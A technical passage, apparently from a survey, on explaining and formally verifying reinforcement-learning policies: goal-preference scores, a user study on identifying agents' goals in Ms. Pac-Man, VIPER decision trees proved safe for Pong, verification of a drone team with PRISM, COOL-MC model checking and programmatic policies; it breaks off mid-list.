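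Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them with one goal and most with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects and 100 runs per pair. To summarise an agent's choices, they gave each object a score s, with

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

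The agent is equally likely to choose either of two objects with equal scores, and a larger gap between the scores makes its choice more predictable. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

These 24 numbers compactly describe what an agent pursues, and could be obtained only because the tests separated colour from shape. They cover only the objects tested and are wrong about roughly one pair in ten, so they are better suited to finding unwanted preferences than to ruling them out. The agents' first goals still influenced their choices after training on the second, which a description based only on data from the last stage of training could miss.

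### Whether people can identify a goal

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when it contains the right information. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, using Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They trained four agents with different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly.

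One hundred people recruited online saw a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent's play from a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
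| Reward summary | A text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Action description | A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Importance map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually give between 21% and 29%, so the last two results are consistent with guessing. The reward summary did better mainly because participants identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time. That agent was probably easier to identify because it was the only one with negative rewards. Participants' accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

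The video was the only explanation that helped with all four goals, but its success ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People often mistook the dot-eater for the ghost-hunter. The two agents can behave alike for a while, and a short clip may not show a moment when their goals require different moves.

Participants also seemed to favour sensible goals. With the action descriptions, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots. The language model that misidentified an exploring robot as a rescuer made a similar error. This bias is a particular problem in a safety review, where the goal that matters most may be one no sensible designer would have intended.

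With the videos, people who felt more confident were generally right more often, but with the action descriptions, people who were "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time, below the rate for guessing. Participants also rated their understanding of the videos and the action descriptions almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. So if a reviewer says an explanation made the agent's goal clear, that is weak evidence that the reviewer has identified the goal.

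Towers and colleagues acknowledge practical weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks, and the agents sometimes played badly, which may have obscured their goals. The task was easier than a real review in one respect, because participants chose from a list that always included the correct goal.

Each explanation in the study covered a single situation, which is the main limit on applying the results to whole-policy descriptions. Someone who read a complete set of rules, or watched an agent in situations chosen to distinguish the four goals, might have done much better. The most successful explanation was the one that showed several consecutive actions, which suggests that seeing more of the agent's behaviour helps.

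## Decision trees extracted from a Pong network and proved correct

The decision tree that exposed the Pong shortcut came from VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) designed to produce controllers that software could prove safe. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, they trained networks to play two versions of Pong, extracted a tree from each, and proved that one of the trees, after a small repair, never loses.

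### How VIPER fits a tree

The simplest way to extract a tree is to record the network's states and actions as it runs and fit a tree to them, a method called behaviour cloning. However, the tree's mistakes take it to states the network never visited. If a tree fitted to the corridor robot's logs goes left once in cell 2, it arrives in cell 1, which does not appear in the logs. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a standard result that the performance a cloned policy loses relative to the original can grow with the square of the run's length, because a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it.

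An older algorithm, DAGGER (short for dataset aggregation), avoids this by collecting data while the tree is in control. VIPER does the same and adds weights:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up the action the network would take in each recorded state, and add the state and that action to a growing dataset.
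3. Give each state s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the network can expect from s. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in fresh runs.

The weight is the same gap in value that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips, as long as the network takes the action with the highest estimated value. For the corridor robot it is 17 in cell 1 and 2 in cells 2, 3 and 4, so a record from cell 1 is 8.5 times as likely to enter the training set. A small tree then uses its few tests where a wrong action would lose a lot of value. Some networks have no Q-function and estimate only the probability of each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability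 in place of the Q-value, so the weight reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may have little to do with the harm that action would cause. The toy Pong network described below was of this kind.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compared these methods on roughly 40,000 distilled policies. DAGGER did better than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and its weighted version did best on Atari games.

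### When the tree that agrees more is worse

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements can mislead. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells and can go left, right or down. The best reward is down a side path near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. In a version with 19 cells, the rewards could be 30 and 29.5. The network goes left eight times, turns down and earns 30.

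Suppose the only trees available are "always left" and "always right". Always-left visits ten cells and agrees with the network in nine of them, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. Always-right agrees with the network in one cell out of ten and gets a reward of 29.5. An algorithm that picks the tree with the fewest disagreements will choose always-left.

Always-right is clearly better when measured by lost reward. VIPER is the decision-tree version of a general method, Q-DAGGER, whose theory measures loss in this way. However, VIPER's weights would not have corrected the choice in this example, because they compare the network's action with the worst one available, not with the one the tree chose. In every cell where either tree disagrees with the network, some action ends the run with no reward, so each disagreement has a weight of 30 and always-left, which has fewer disagreements,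 still scores better. Li and colleagues criticise VIPER for this, saying it separates right actions from wrong ones without grading the wrong ones. Their own algorithm gives each action its own penalty when it chooses a test.

Always-left would still be the better description of the network, since it is wrong about only one cell in ten. Always-right is useless as a description, though it is a good replacement for the network. VIPER is designed to find replacements, and Li and colleagues note that the data it gathers can make the tree less consistent with the network, because the data includes states the network might never reach. *ReShap* fits its trees only to states the network visits, which is better for a description but reintroduces the weakness of cloning.

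### A guarantee about reward

Let J be a policy's expected total cost, which is its expected return with the sign reversed. For Q-DAGGER, Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds, at least one of the fitted policies satisfies

J(tree) ≤ J(network) + Tε + a constant-order term

Here T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the average weighted training loss of the best policy in the permitted class. Earlier sections used ε for the disagreement rate. The last term does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors, but the theorem does not specify its size. The corresponding bound for DAGGER multiplies Tε by the largest drop in total reward that a single wrong action can cause, which may itself be proportional to T.

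The guarantee limits how much reward the tree can lose, but it doesn't limit unsafe acts. For a delivery that starts in cell 1, going left lowers the corridor robot's return by 17 points. A tree whose average return from there was only 0.17 below the network's could therefore send the robot down the stairs once in 100 deliveries. The bound also compares the tree with the network, so a tree as dangerous as the network can satisfy it.

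Even this guarantee is not proved for decision trees. The proof requires a convex loss function, roughly one with no false minima where a search could get stuck, and the loss for trees is not convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

### Smaller trees for Atari Pong

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues started from a network that took the screen image as input and won every point in 50 games. The decision tree they extracted from it took only a short list of numbers, giving the ball's position and velocity and the position and motion of the agent's own paddle. These inputs left out the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have shown whether the network relied on it.

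After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that also won every point. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each of three scores, on a scale from −21 to 21.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree wins, because they had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next. They proved only a local property at five states. This property, called robustness, is how far every input can shift before the tree's action might change. Each calculation took less than three seconds. The Reluplex solver, applied to a separate network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cautions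 against using such timings to measure interpretability, since the software for checking trees is very different from the software for checking networks.

### Proving that a tree never loses

For a full proof, Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler game. A ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, a wall replaces the opponent, and a paddle 8 units long slides along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. A trained network played the maximum of 250 steps in each of 50 runs. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves), which also played perfectly.

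By the rule of three, 50 perfect runs show only that the tree loses fewer than 6% of games. The proof covers every game and begins with an invariant, a statement that stays true however long the game lasts. The invariant is that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units per step, so a trip down and back up covers at most 40 units and takes at most 40 steps. If the invariant holds for every start in the upper half, each return counts as a new start, so the paddle never misses.

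To check the statement, Bastani and colleagues combined the game and the tree into one piecewise linear system, where the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region of states. Each leaf of the tree fixes the action for a region. Between bounces, the ball's next position is its old position plus its velocity, and the paddle's next position is its old position plus a fixed amount. Bounces add more regions with their own linear rules.

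They then wrote these rules out for 40 consecutive steps and added the conditions that the ball starts in the upper half and never returns there. The second condition is the negation of the claim. The Z3 solver searched for numbers that satisfy the rules and both conditions. Any such numbers are a counterexample, a specific start from which the tree loses. If none exist, the claim holds for every start in the range.

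Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found two repairs. The first adds a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The second lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. They reran the solver with each repair, and it proved that no counterexample remained. Every check took less than five seconds. The second repair changes the game rather than the tree, so its proof applies only to a system with the longer paddle.

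Both proofs assume that the ball starts in the upper half at a permitted speed, that it bounces without losing energy, and that the tree receives the exact state. These assumptions hold by definition in toy Pong because the model used in the proofs defines the game. Engineers proving the same thing about a real machine would have to justify each assumption.

### The network behind the proof

In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not share the counterexample, but that they have "no way of knowing" whether the network has others.

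The extraction had therefore introduced a failure that the network did not have, so anyone using the unrepaired tree to describe the network would have wrongly expected the network to fail too. The repaired tree could instead hide a failure, because it never loses and the network might. The repair makes the tree harder to justify as a description of the network, since the test was added to make the tree safe, whether or not it matches the network.

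The perfect scores do not show that the proof about the tree also holds for the network, and Bastani and colleagues do not report how often the two agree. The repaired tree's probability of harm, p, is zero within the declared range, so the bound p + Hε on the network would reduce to Hε, and nobody measured the disagreement rate ε.

The proof strongly supports deploying the tree but provides almost no evidence for trusting the network. The tree also played as well as the network, so there was little reason to keep the network in control.

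### From ten proved steps to two hundred

The same paper contains a weaker proof about cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single test earned a perfect score over 200 steps. Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, studied what happens later in the run. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees from another network and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. Their verifier starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's tests, applies the tree's action for each piece, encloses each result in a new box and repeats. The new boxes are slightly too large, so a proof of safety is reliable, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

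None of the 21 trees passed. To rule out false alarms, König and colleagues also ran the trees from 100 million random starts and found real failures in 20 trees. One tree, which has a near-perfect average return and passes the ten-step check, failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. At that rate, engineers would need about 25 million test runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Bastani and colleagues named automatic repair as a goal for future research in 2018, and *VESPA* provides a version of it. When the verifier finds a failure, the program traces it back to the states that led to it and starts half of the next training runs from those states. It then verifies the retrained tree and repeats the cycle. These trees learn directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy.

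On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 when the extra training used ordinary starts. No tree was proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average return fell from 496 to 423. On a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. Ordinary retraining succeeded in 46 of 60, so much of the gain came from repeated training and checking rather than from the counterexamples.

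### Tree size and readability

At ten seconds a test, a person could check the 15 tests in the toy Pong tree in a few minutes and the Atari Pong tree in about an hour. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. It scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. That tree has 9,757 nodes, 4,878 of them tests. Reading those tests at the same rate would take more than 13 hours, and the reader would be unlikely to remember the first branch by the end.

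*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* points out that the number of nodes is an imperfect measure of a tree's readability, because a single decision uses only one path. If the half-cheetah tree were evenly balanced, finding any one action would take about 13 tests. But a safety reviewer has to understand the whole policy, which may be harder with a very deep tree than with a compact network.

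Readers also have to understand what the tests in a tree measure. *ReShap* fits trees to Atari games using 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen. Nobody chose these features to represent a ball or a paddle, so even a short tree built on them could be hard to interpret.

Limiting a tree's size can make it perform worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed each tree at most 1,024 leaves. Their tree for the half-cheetah task scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network, although trees for several simpler tasks matched their networks. They then pruned the trees further. Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores the branches if the reward has dropped too far.

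That method is risky for a safety case. Ordinary deliveries never use a branch that handles cell 1 of the corridor, so removing that branch does not lower the reward, and the check will not restore it. Engineers who prune a tree this way should repeat any safety proof on the smaller tree. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for readability and that user studies are still needed.

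### Optimising a small tree directly

Imitation can make trees larger than necessary. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that small trees waste tests on copying the teacher in states the tree will never reach. Their method, OMDT, uses no teacher. It expresses the environment and the permitted shape of the tree as one optimisation problem, and a solver searches for the tree with the highest expected return. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no tree of that size does better. In 8 of 13 small environments, trees with seven tests came close to the best possible policy of any size.

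*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) includes a maze in which accepting a slightly longer route allows a much simpler policy. The best route takes 12.8 steps on average, and describing it requires a tree with four levels of tests. A tree with two levels averages 13.3 steps because it avoids an awkward staircase-shaped corner that the best route uses. An algorithm that copied the best route would have to include tests for that corner.

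The main obstacle is scale. OMDT handled environments of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, made the search about ten times faster by alternating between evaluating the current tree and improving it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also took an existing tree for a model with 1.5 million states and shrank it from 236 tests to 22, while losing less than 1% of its performance. All three methods need a complete model that lists the states and the probabilities of moving between them, which engineers seldom have for a physical system.

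"Optimal" in these papers usually refers to expected return, not safety. The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues can also maximise the probability of reaching a chosen set of states, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

Other researchers have kept the network as a teacher and changed the form of the tree. Saulières reports that MoËT, which combines several trees, chooses the same action as its network more often than VIPER does and earns more reward.

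### Trees for several agents

When several agents act together, each tree has to work alongside the others. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, first applied VIPER to one agent at a time while the networks controlled the rest. Each tree therefore learned to work with expert partners, but in use its partners would be other imperfect trees. Their second algorithm, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other trees will do. It coordinated the agents better with trees at most six levels deep. Milani and colleagues say they intend to deploy the trees, not the networks.

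MAVIPER is slow because it trains the trees jointly. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) instead weight each recorded situation by how much a bad joint action would harm the team, then fit each tree separately to the same data. On standard coordination tasks and simulated traffic signals, their method matched the best earlier methods in much less time. They also want people to be able to correct and refit the trees quickly.

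When agents interact, it is harder to revise their trees quickly and still have a valid proof. The safety of one signal's tree can depend on what the neighbouring signals do, so changing a single tree may invalidate a proof about the group. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, with about 1,800 tests for each drone.

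## Decision trees for a team of drones: how far a proof about the tree covers the network

Engineers could deploy the repaired Pong tree and discard the network. Farooq and Iqbal study the harder case, in which the networks stay in control and the trees serve as evidence about them. In their main tests, five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid must capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, each drone moves one cell or stays put, and sends one of 128 message codes to the drones within eight cells. The central safety claim is that drones collide in at most 1% of missions.

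### From five networks to a model of two drones

Each network receives the messages and 14 numbers from its drone's sensors. Trees fitted to the raw numbers chose the network's action only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features by hand. Spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this rate to 89.4%. Features of the messages and of the drones in range raised it to 94.7%, and features of the task, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%.

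The researchers used CART to fit the trees, which have about 1,800 tests each, to 100,000 decisions recorded from 1,000 missions. They did not use VIPER's extra rounds, so the data come only from states that the networks reach, which suits trees meant to describe the networks.

Software then translates the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. Every test has to use whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5 cells" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The translation also adds randomness, so PRISM checks a randomised version of each tree. If a leaf's action matches the network's in 94% of held-out cases, the translated tree takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. Without the randomness, the calculated collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%.

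Five drones have too many joint states to check together, so Farooq and Iqbal analyse them in pairs. Every collision involves at least one pair, so the chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for the ten pairs. But how two drones behave also depends on the other three. Each pair's model replaces those three with averages from another 1,000 simulated missions, which give the probability of each move in 48 kinds of situation, defined by the region of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance to them. Each model has about 160,000 states, and the whole analysis takes 52 minutes.

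The model met 16 of 18 required properties, including all five safety properties, with a collision probability of 0.3%. It failed on capturing all three targets (43.8% of missions, against a required 50%) and on dividing roles among the drones. The collision formula, as printed, only checks whether two drones are in the same cell, so it would miss a collision in which two neighbouring drones swapped cells in one step and passed through each other.

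### The error bound with real figures

With a disagreement rate of 2.1% and runs of 200 steps, the bound p + Hε gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal call this result vacuous.

A better formula would probably not make the argument work. If disagreements were independent, the chance of a run without any would be 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%, so about 99% of runs would contain at least one. The claim allows disagreements in at most 0.7% of runs, because 0.3% of the 1% limit is already used. Real disagreements probably cluster, which would put them in fewer runs, but the share of runs affected would have to be about 140 times smaller for the claim to hold.

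The formula also treats the team as a single policy. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in 200 steps, and a disagreement on any one of those decisions can change what happens next. If the 2.1% applies to each drone's decisions, the bound for the team is about 21.

Farooq and Iqbal reply that it matters where the disagreements occur. They found that 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others in range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. They argue that this is why the collision figures for trees and networks are so close. The explanation is plausible, but 7% is the share of disagreements that occur at close range, not the rate of disagreement there. If drones were that close in only 2% of decisions, the tree and network would disagree in about 7% of them, more than three times the average rate. A full-length mission would also contain about 1.5 close-range disagreements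 on average (7% of 2.1% of 1,000 decisions). Disagreements at longer range can also put two drones on paths that cross later.

### Simulating the networks directly

Farooq and Iqbal ran the actual networks for 10,000 simulated missions instead of using the bound. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of sampling error for the simulated figures.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
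|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | ≤ 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Boundary violation | ≤ 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | ≥ 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | ≥ 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets captured | ≥ 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | ≥ 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

The paper says that the safety deviations all lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but in its own table every difference is larger than the margin. Rounding could explain the excess in the collision figures, which are very close, but most of the other differences are too large for that. The differences are harmless here because the tree model's figures are more pessimistic than the networks' in every row, but the method doesn't guarantee this for another team of drones.

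The paper reports a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, and the reward for mission success requires capturing every target. Yet the simulated networks captured every target in only 48.2% of missions. The two figures may rest on different definitions or test conditions, but anyone using them in a safety case would have to state which of these explains the difference.

The simulation alone supports the collision claim. It produced about 20 collisions in 10,000 missions, a rate of 0.2%, which puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Even two collisions in 1,000 missions would have been enough, since that would put the true rate below 0.63%. If the tree model had given 2% and the simulation 0.2%, engineers would have had good reason to trust the simulation and look for a fault in the model.

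The trees are more useful for human inspection than for covering properties that the simulation left out. The published comparison covers six of the 18 properties and omits two safety properties, avoiding deadlock and keeping the drones connected, but engineers could count those failures in the same 10,000 missions. For inspection, Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. An auditor might find a suspicious rule there and then test the networks in the situations where it applies.

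### Errors that add up across pairs

For seven drones, the sum over 21 pairs gives a collision probability of 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each pair, or 1.68 points in total. Adding this to 0.41% gives 2.09%, which is above the 1% limit, although they say the result stays well below it. The same allowance for the ten pairs in the five-drone team gives 1.1%, also above the limit.

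The allowance is probably too large. The researchers got the figure of 0.08 points by halving the data for the neighbour model and measuring how far the total collision probability moved. If the figure describes the total, they should add it only once, which gives 0.49%. But one such test does not establish a worst case, so neither this sum nor the original one is a proven upper limit.

### Other starting positions

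The trees would be more useful if they could support claims about conditions nobody had simulated. All the results assume the drones start in random cells spread evenly over the grid. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover starts that are clustered, near the boundary or chosen by an adversary. They point out that engineers can put new starting positions into the PRISM model and check it again without fitting new trees.

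The new result would be about the trees. To apply it to the networks, engineers would have to assume that fidelity stays high from the new positions, where nobody has measured it. Fidelity could well fall there, because most disagreements occur when a drone has several others in range, and drones that start in a cluster are in that situation from the first step. If crowded states made up 20% of ordinary decisions, the disagreement rate in them would already be about 7%. The averages that stand in for the other drones also come from ordinary missions. To measure fidelity from clustered starts, engineers would have to run the networks there, and they could then observe directly how often drones controlled by the networks collide.

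A description that matches a network perfectly in ordinary conditions may not match it in new ones. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate a taxi-driving policy that could always complete five jobs without running out of fuel. An exhaustive calculation showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically in every state they could reach during those five jobs. When five of the 82 were tested on seven jobs, their chances of finishing ranged from 0 to 100%, and with nine jobs all five were certain to fail. A description could therefore match one of these networks exactly on five jobs and be completely wrong about it on seven.

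Evenly spread starts can also be a poor way to find failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) selects starts where the agents' value functions give very different estimates of the reward the team will earn. In most configurations tested, these starts exposed more low-reward runs than random starts or an evolutionary search. The method needs a separate value function for each agent, which the kind of training used for the drones does not usually produce.

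### Interval models

Farooq and Iqbal do not claim their collision figure is a conservative bound. To get one, they propose interval Markov chains, which give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker then finds the worst result possible within those ranges. In an example from *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a system moves from location 1 to location 2 with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and otherwise stays. The chance that it is still in location 1 after two steps is 1% if the probability of moving is 0.9, but it could be as high as 2.25%.

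The ranges in the drone model would come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a probability from a count. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses the same method because it gives tighter intervals than some alternatives. Farooq and Iqbal expect the 99% intervals to be 0.03 to 0.05 wide, and they estimate that this width would raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

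Those widths look too small. The median situation in the neighbour model has 87 samples. Even if the drones never made a certain move in 87 samples, the 99% interval for that move would run from 0 to 0.059. For a move they made about half the time, the interval would be more than 0.25 wide. Four of the 48 situations never occurred in the data, so a cautious interval there would run from 0 to 1.

The true probabilities must also all lie within their intervals simultaneously at the stated confidence, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) requires. The drones have five actions in each of 44 observed situations, which makes 220 intervals. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about two will be wrong. Dividing the 1% among all 220 would fix this, but the interval for a move never seen in 87 samples would then reach 0.12.

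A larger difficulty is that these intervals measure uncertainty about the neighbouring drones, not the gap between tree and network. Engineers could put intervals on the leaves of the trees as well, but they would need far more data. The 20,000 held-out decisions average about 11 for each of a tree's 1,801 leaves. Even if the network agreed with a leaf all 11 times, the 99% interval would allow a disagreement rate of up to 38%. A low average disagreement rate for a leaf also wouldn't rule out a particular state in which the network always disagrees.

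In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) carried out a full analysis with intervals on a simulated car that estimates its position from images. They knew the controller and the physics, so their intervals only had to cover errors in the position estimates. After calculating the worst case, they collected data in a new environment and estimated the probability that its error rates fell within the original intervals. A similar check would help the drone study with other starting positions, because it would show when the old model no longer fitted.

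Another approach compares whole runs instead of single decisions. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) trained small controllers to imitate a larger one that works from images, and calculated every path the small controllers could take. They then ran both kinds of controller from the same random starts and recorded the greatest distance between the two paths in each run. With 99 runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the paths in a new run from the same distribution will stay within the 95th-smallest of these distances. Widening the calculated paths by that distance gives a result about the original controller.

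This method tolerates harmless disagreements, which the bound Hε does not. It would still work poorly for drones that pass within a cell or two of each other, because that leaves little room for a margin. Its guarantee also covers only starts drawn from the sampled distribution.

### Building the model from the network itself

Engineers can avoid the gap between tree and network by building the formal model from the network's own actions. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this. The tool begins at the starting state of a formal model of the environment, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until none remain. The result is a Markov chain of everything the network can do in that environment, called the policy-induced chain, which a model checker uses to calculate the probability of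 harm. The disagreement rate ε is zero because the network itself supplies every action in the chain.

The chain also leaves out actions the policy never takes, which can make a large problem small enough to check. In one task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. With 10 by 10 cells, the full model has 119 million transitions, and the model checker ran out of memory. The chain for one trained network has 29 million transitions and fit in memory. It took 52 minutes to build and less than four minutes to check. With 12 by 12 cells, checking the chain failed too.

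Engineers can learn from a chain with a million states, too large to read, by changing what the network receives and repeating the calculation. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a network that plans maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Under the network's policy, the chance that a bridge fails is 3.55%, although the best possible policy would reduce it to zero. A ranking of input features suggested that the network was more sensitive to the condition of the first bridge than to that of the others. Yet when Gross replaced that bridge's exact rating with one of three coarse grades, the failure probability barely changed. A feature can therefore rank high without its exact value mattering for safety. Gross cautions that the bridge model uses artificial deterioration rates, so the 3.55% is exact only for the model.

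The chain also shows which decisions lead directly to harm. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, extracted those decisions for a cleaning robot and had a language model suggest replacements. When they rebuilt the chain with the new actions, the probability of running out of energy fell from 60% to 41%. Using the network's own second choices instead raised it to 66%, so they had to recalculate the probability to know whether a replacement helped.

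This approach works with any policy that can supply an action for each state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied it to five small language models. Four had at least a 96% chance of falling through the ice in a simple grid game, compared with 18% for a trained network. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four positions, too few to get to the goal. Checking one model took more than four hours, even though the game has only 17 states.

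Farooq and Iqbal considered such tools but wrote that they are limited to single agents and cannot handle decentralised communication. The first objection is too broad, because Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, extended COOL-MC to agents that take turns and checked more than 100 of them in a very simple game. In a harder game with three agents, the calculated collision probability was 36%. But the extension does not cover the drones, which act simultaneously, see only part of the grid and exchange messages.

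COOL-MC also needs a policy whose action depends only on the current state, but Farooq and Iqbal trained the drones with a recurrent algorithm, which normally gives a network a memory of earlier steps. The model would have to include that memory in the state, and the memory's many possible values could make the chain far too large. Randomness is easier to handle. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) includes every action a stochastic policy might take, which gives exact results, whereas following only the most likely action gives an estimate.

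A smaller team would be a realistic place to start. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal were able to check a joint model of all the trees, and found a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs. If engineers retrained the three networks without memory, they could try running the networks themselves, including the messages they send, at each state of a similar model instead of using the trees.

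## Programs extracted from driving and control policies

A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes and gives one output for each box, so it cannot concisely express a rule such as "steer back in proportion to the drift". Suppose the steering command should rise in a straight line from −1 to 1 as a car drifts across the road. A tree needs 100 leaves to stay within 0.01 of that line, while a program needs one multiplication. Programs can also store earlier readings and repeat steps.

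*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines programmatic policy synthesis as approximating a target policy with a program in a domain-specific language (a small language designed for one kind of task). In practice, most researchers choose programs mainly by the reward they earn, so a program often describes the network poorly even when it performs well enough to replace it.

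### Searching for a racing program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) and tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A neural network first learned to drive by reinforcement learning, using 29 sensor readings to set the accelerator and the steering. NDPS then searched for a program that drives similarly.

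The policy language has constants, arithmetic and two operations on past sensor readings. "Peek" retrieves one reading, and "fold" combines several, such as by adding the last five. Even this small language allows far too many programs to search, so the researchers wrote a template, called a sketch, that permits only programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard type in engineering. A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. The sketch leaves open the sensors, the constants and the conditions for switching.

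The search has five steps:

1. The network drives one lap while the software records its sensor readings and actions.
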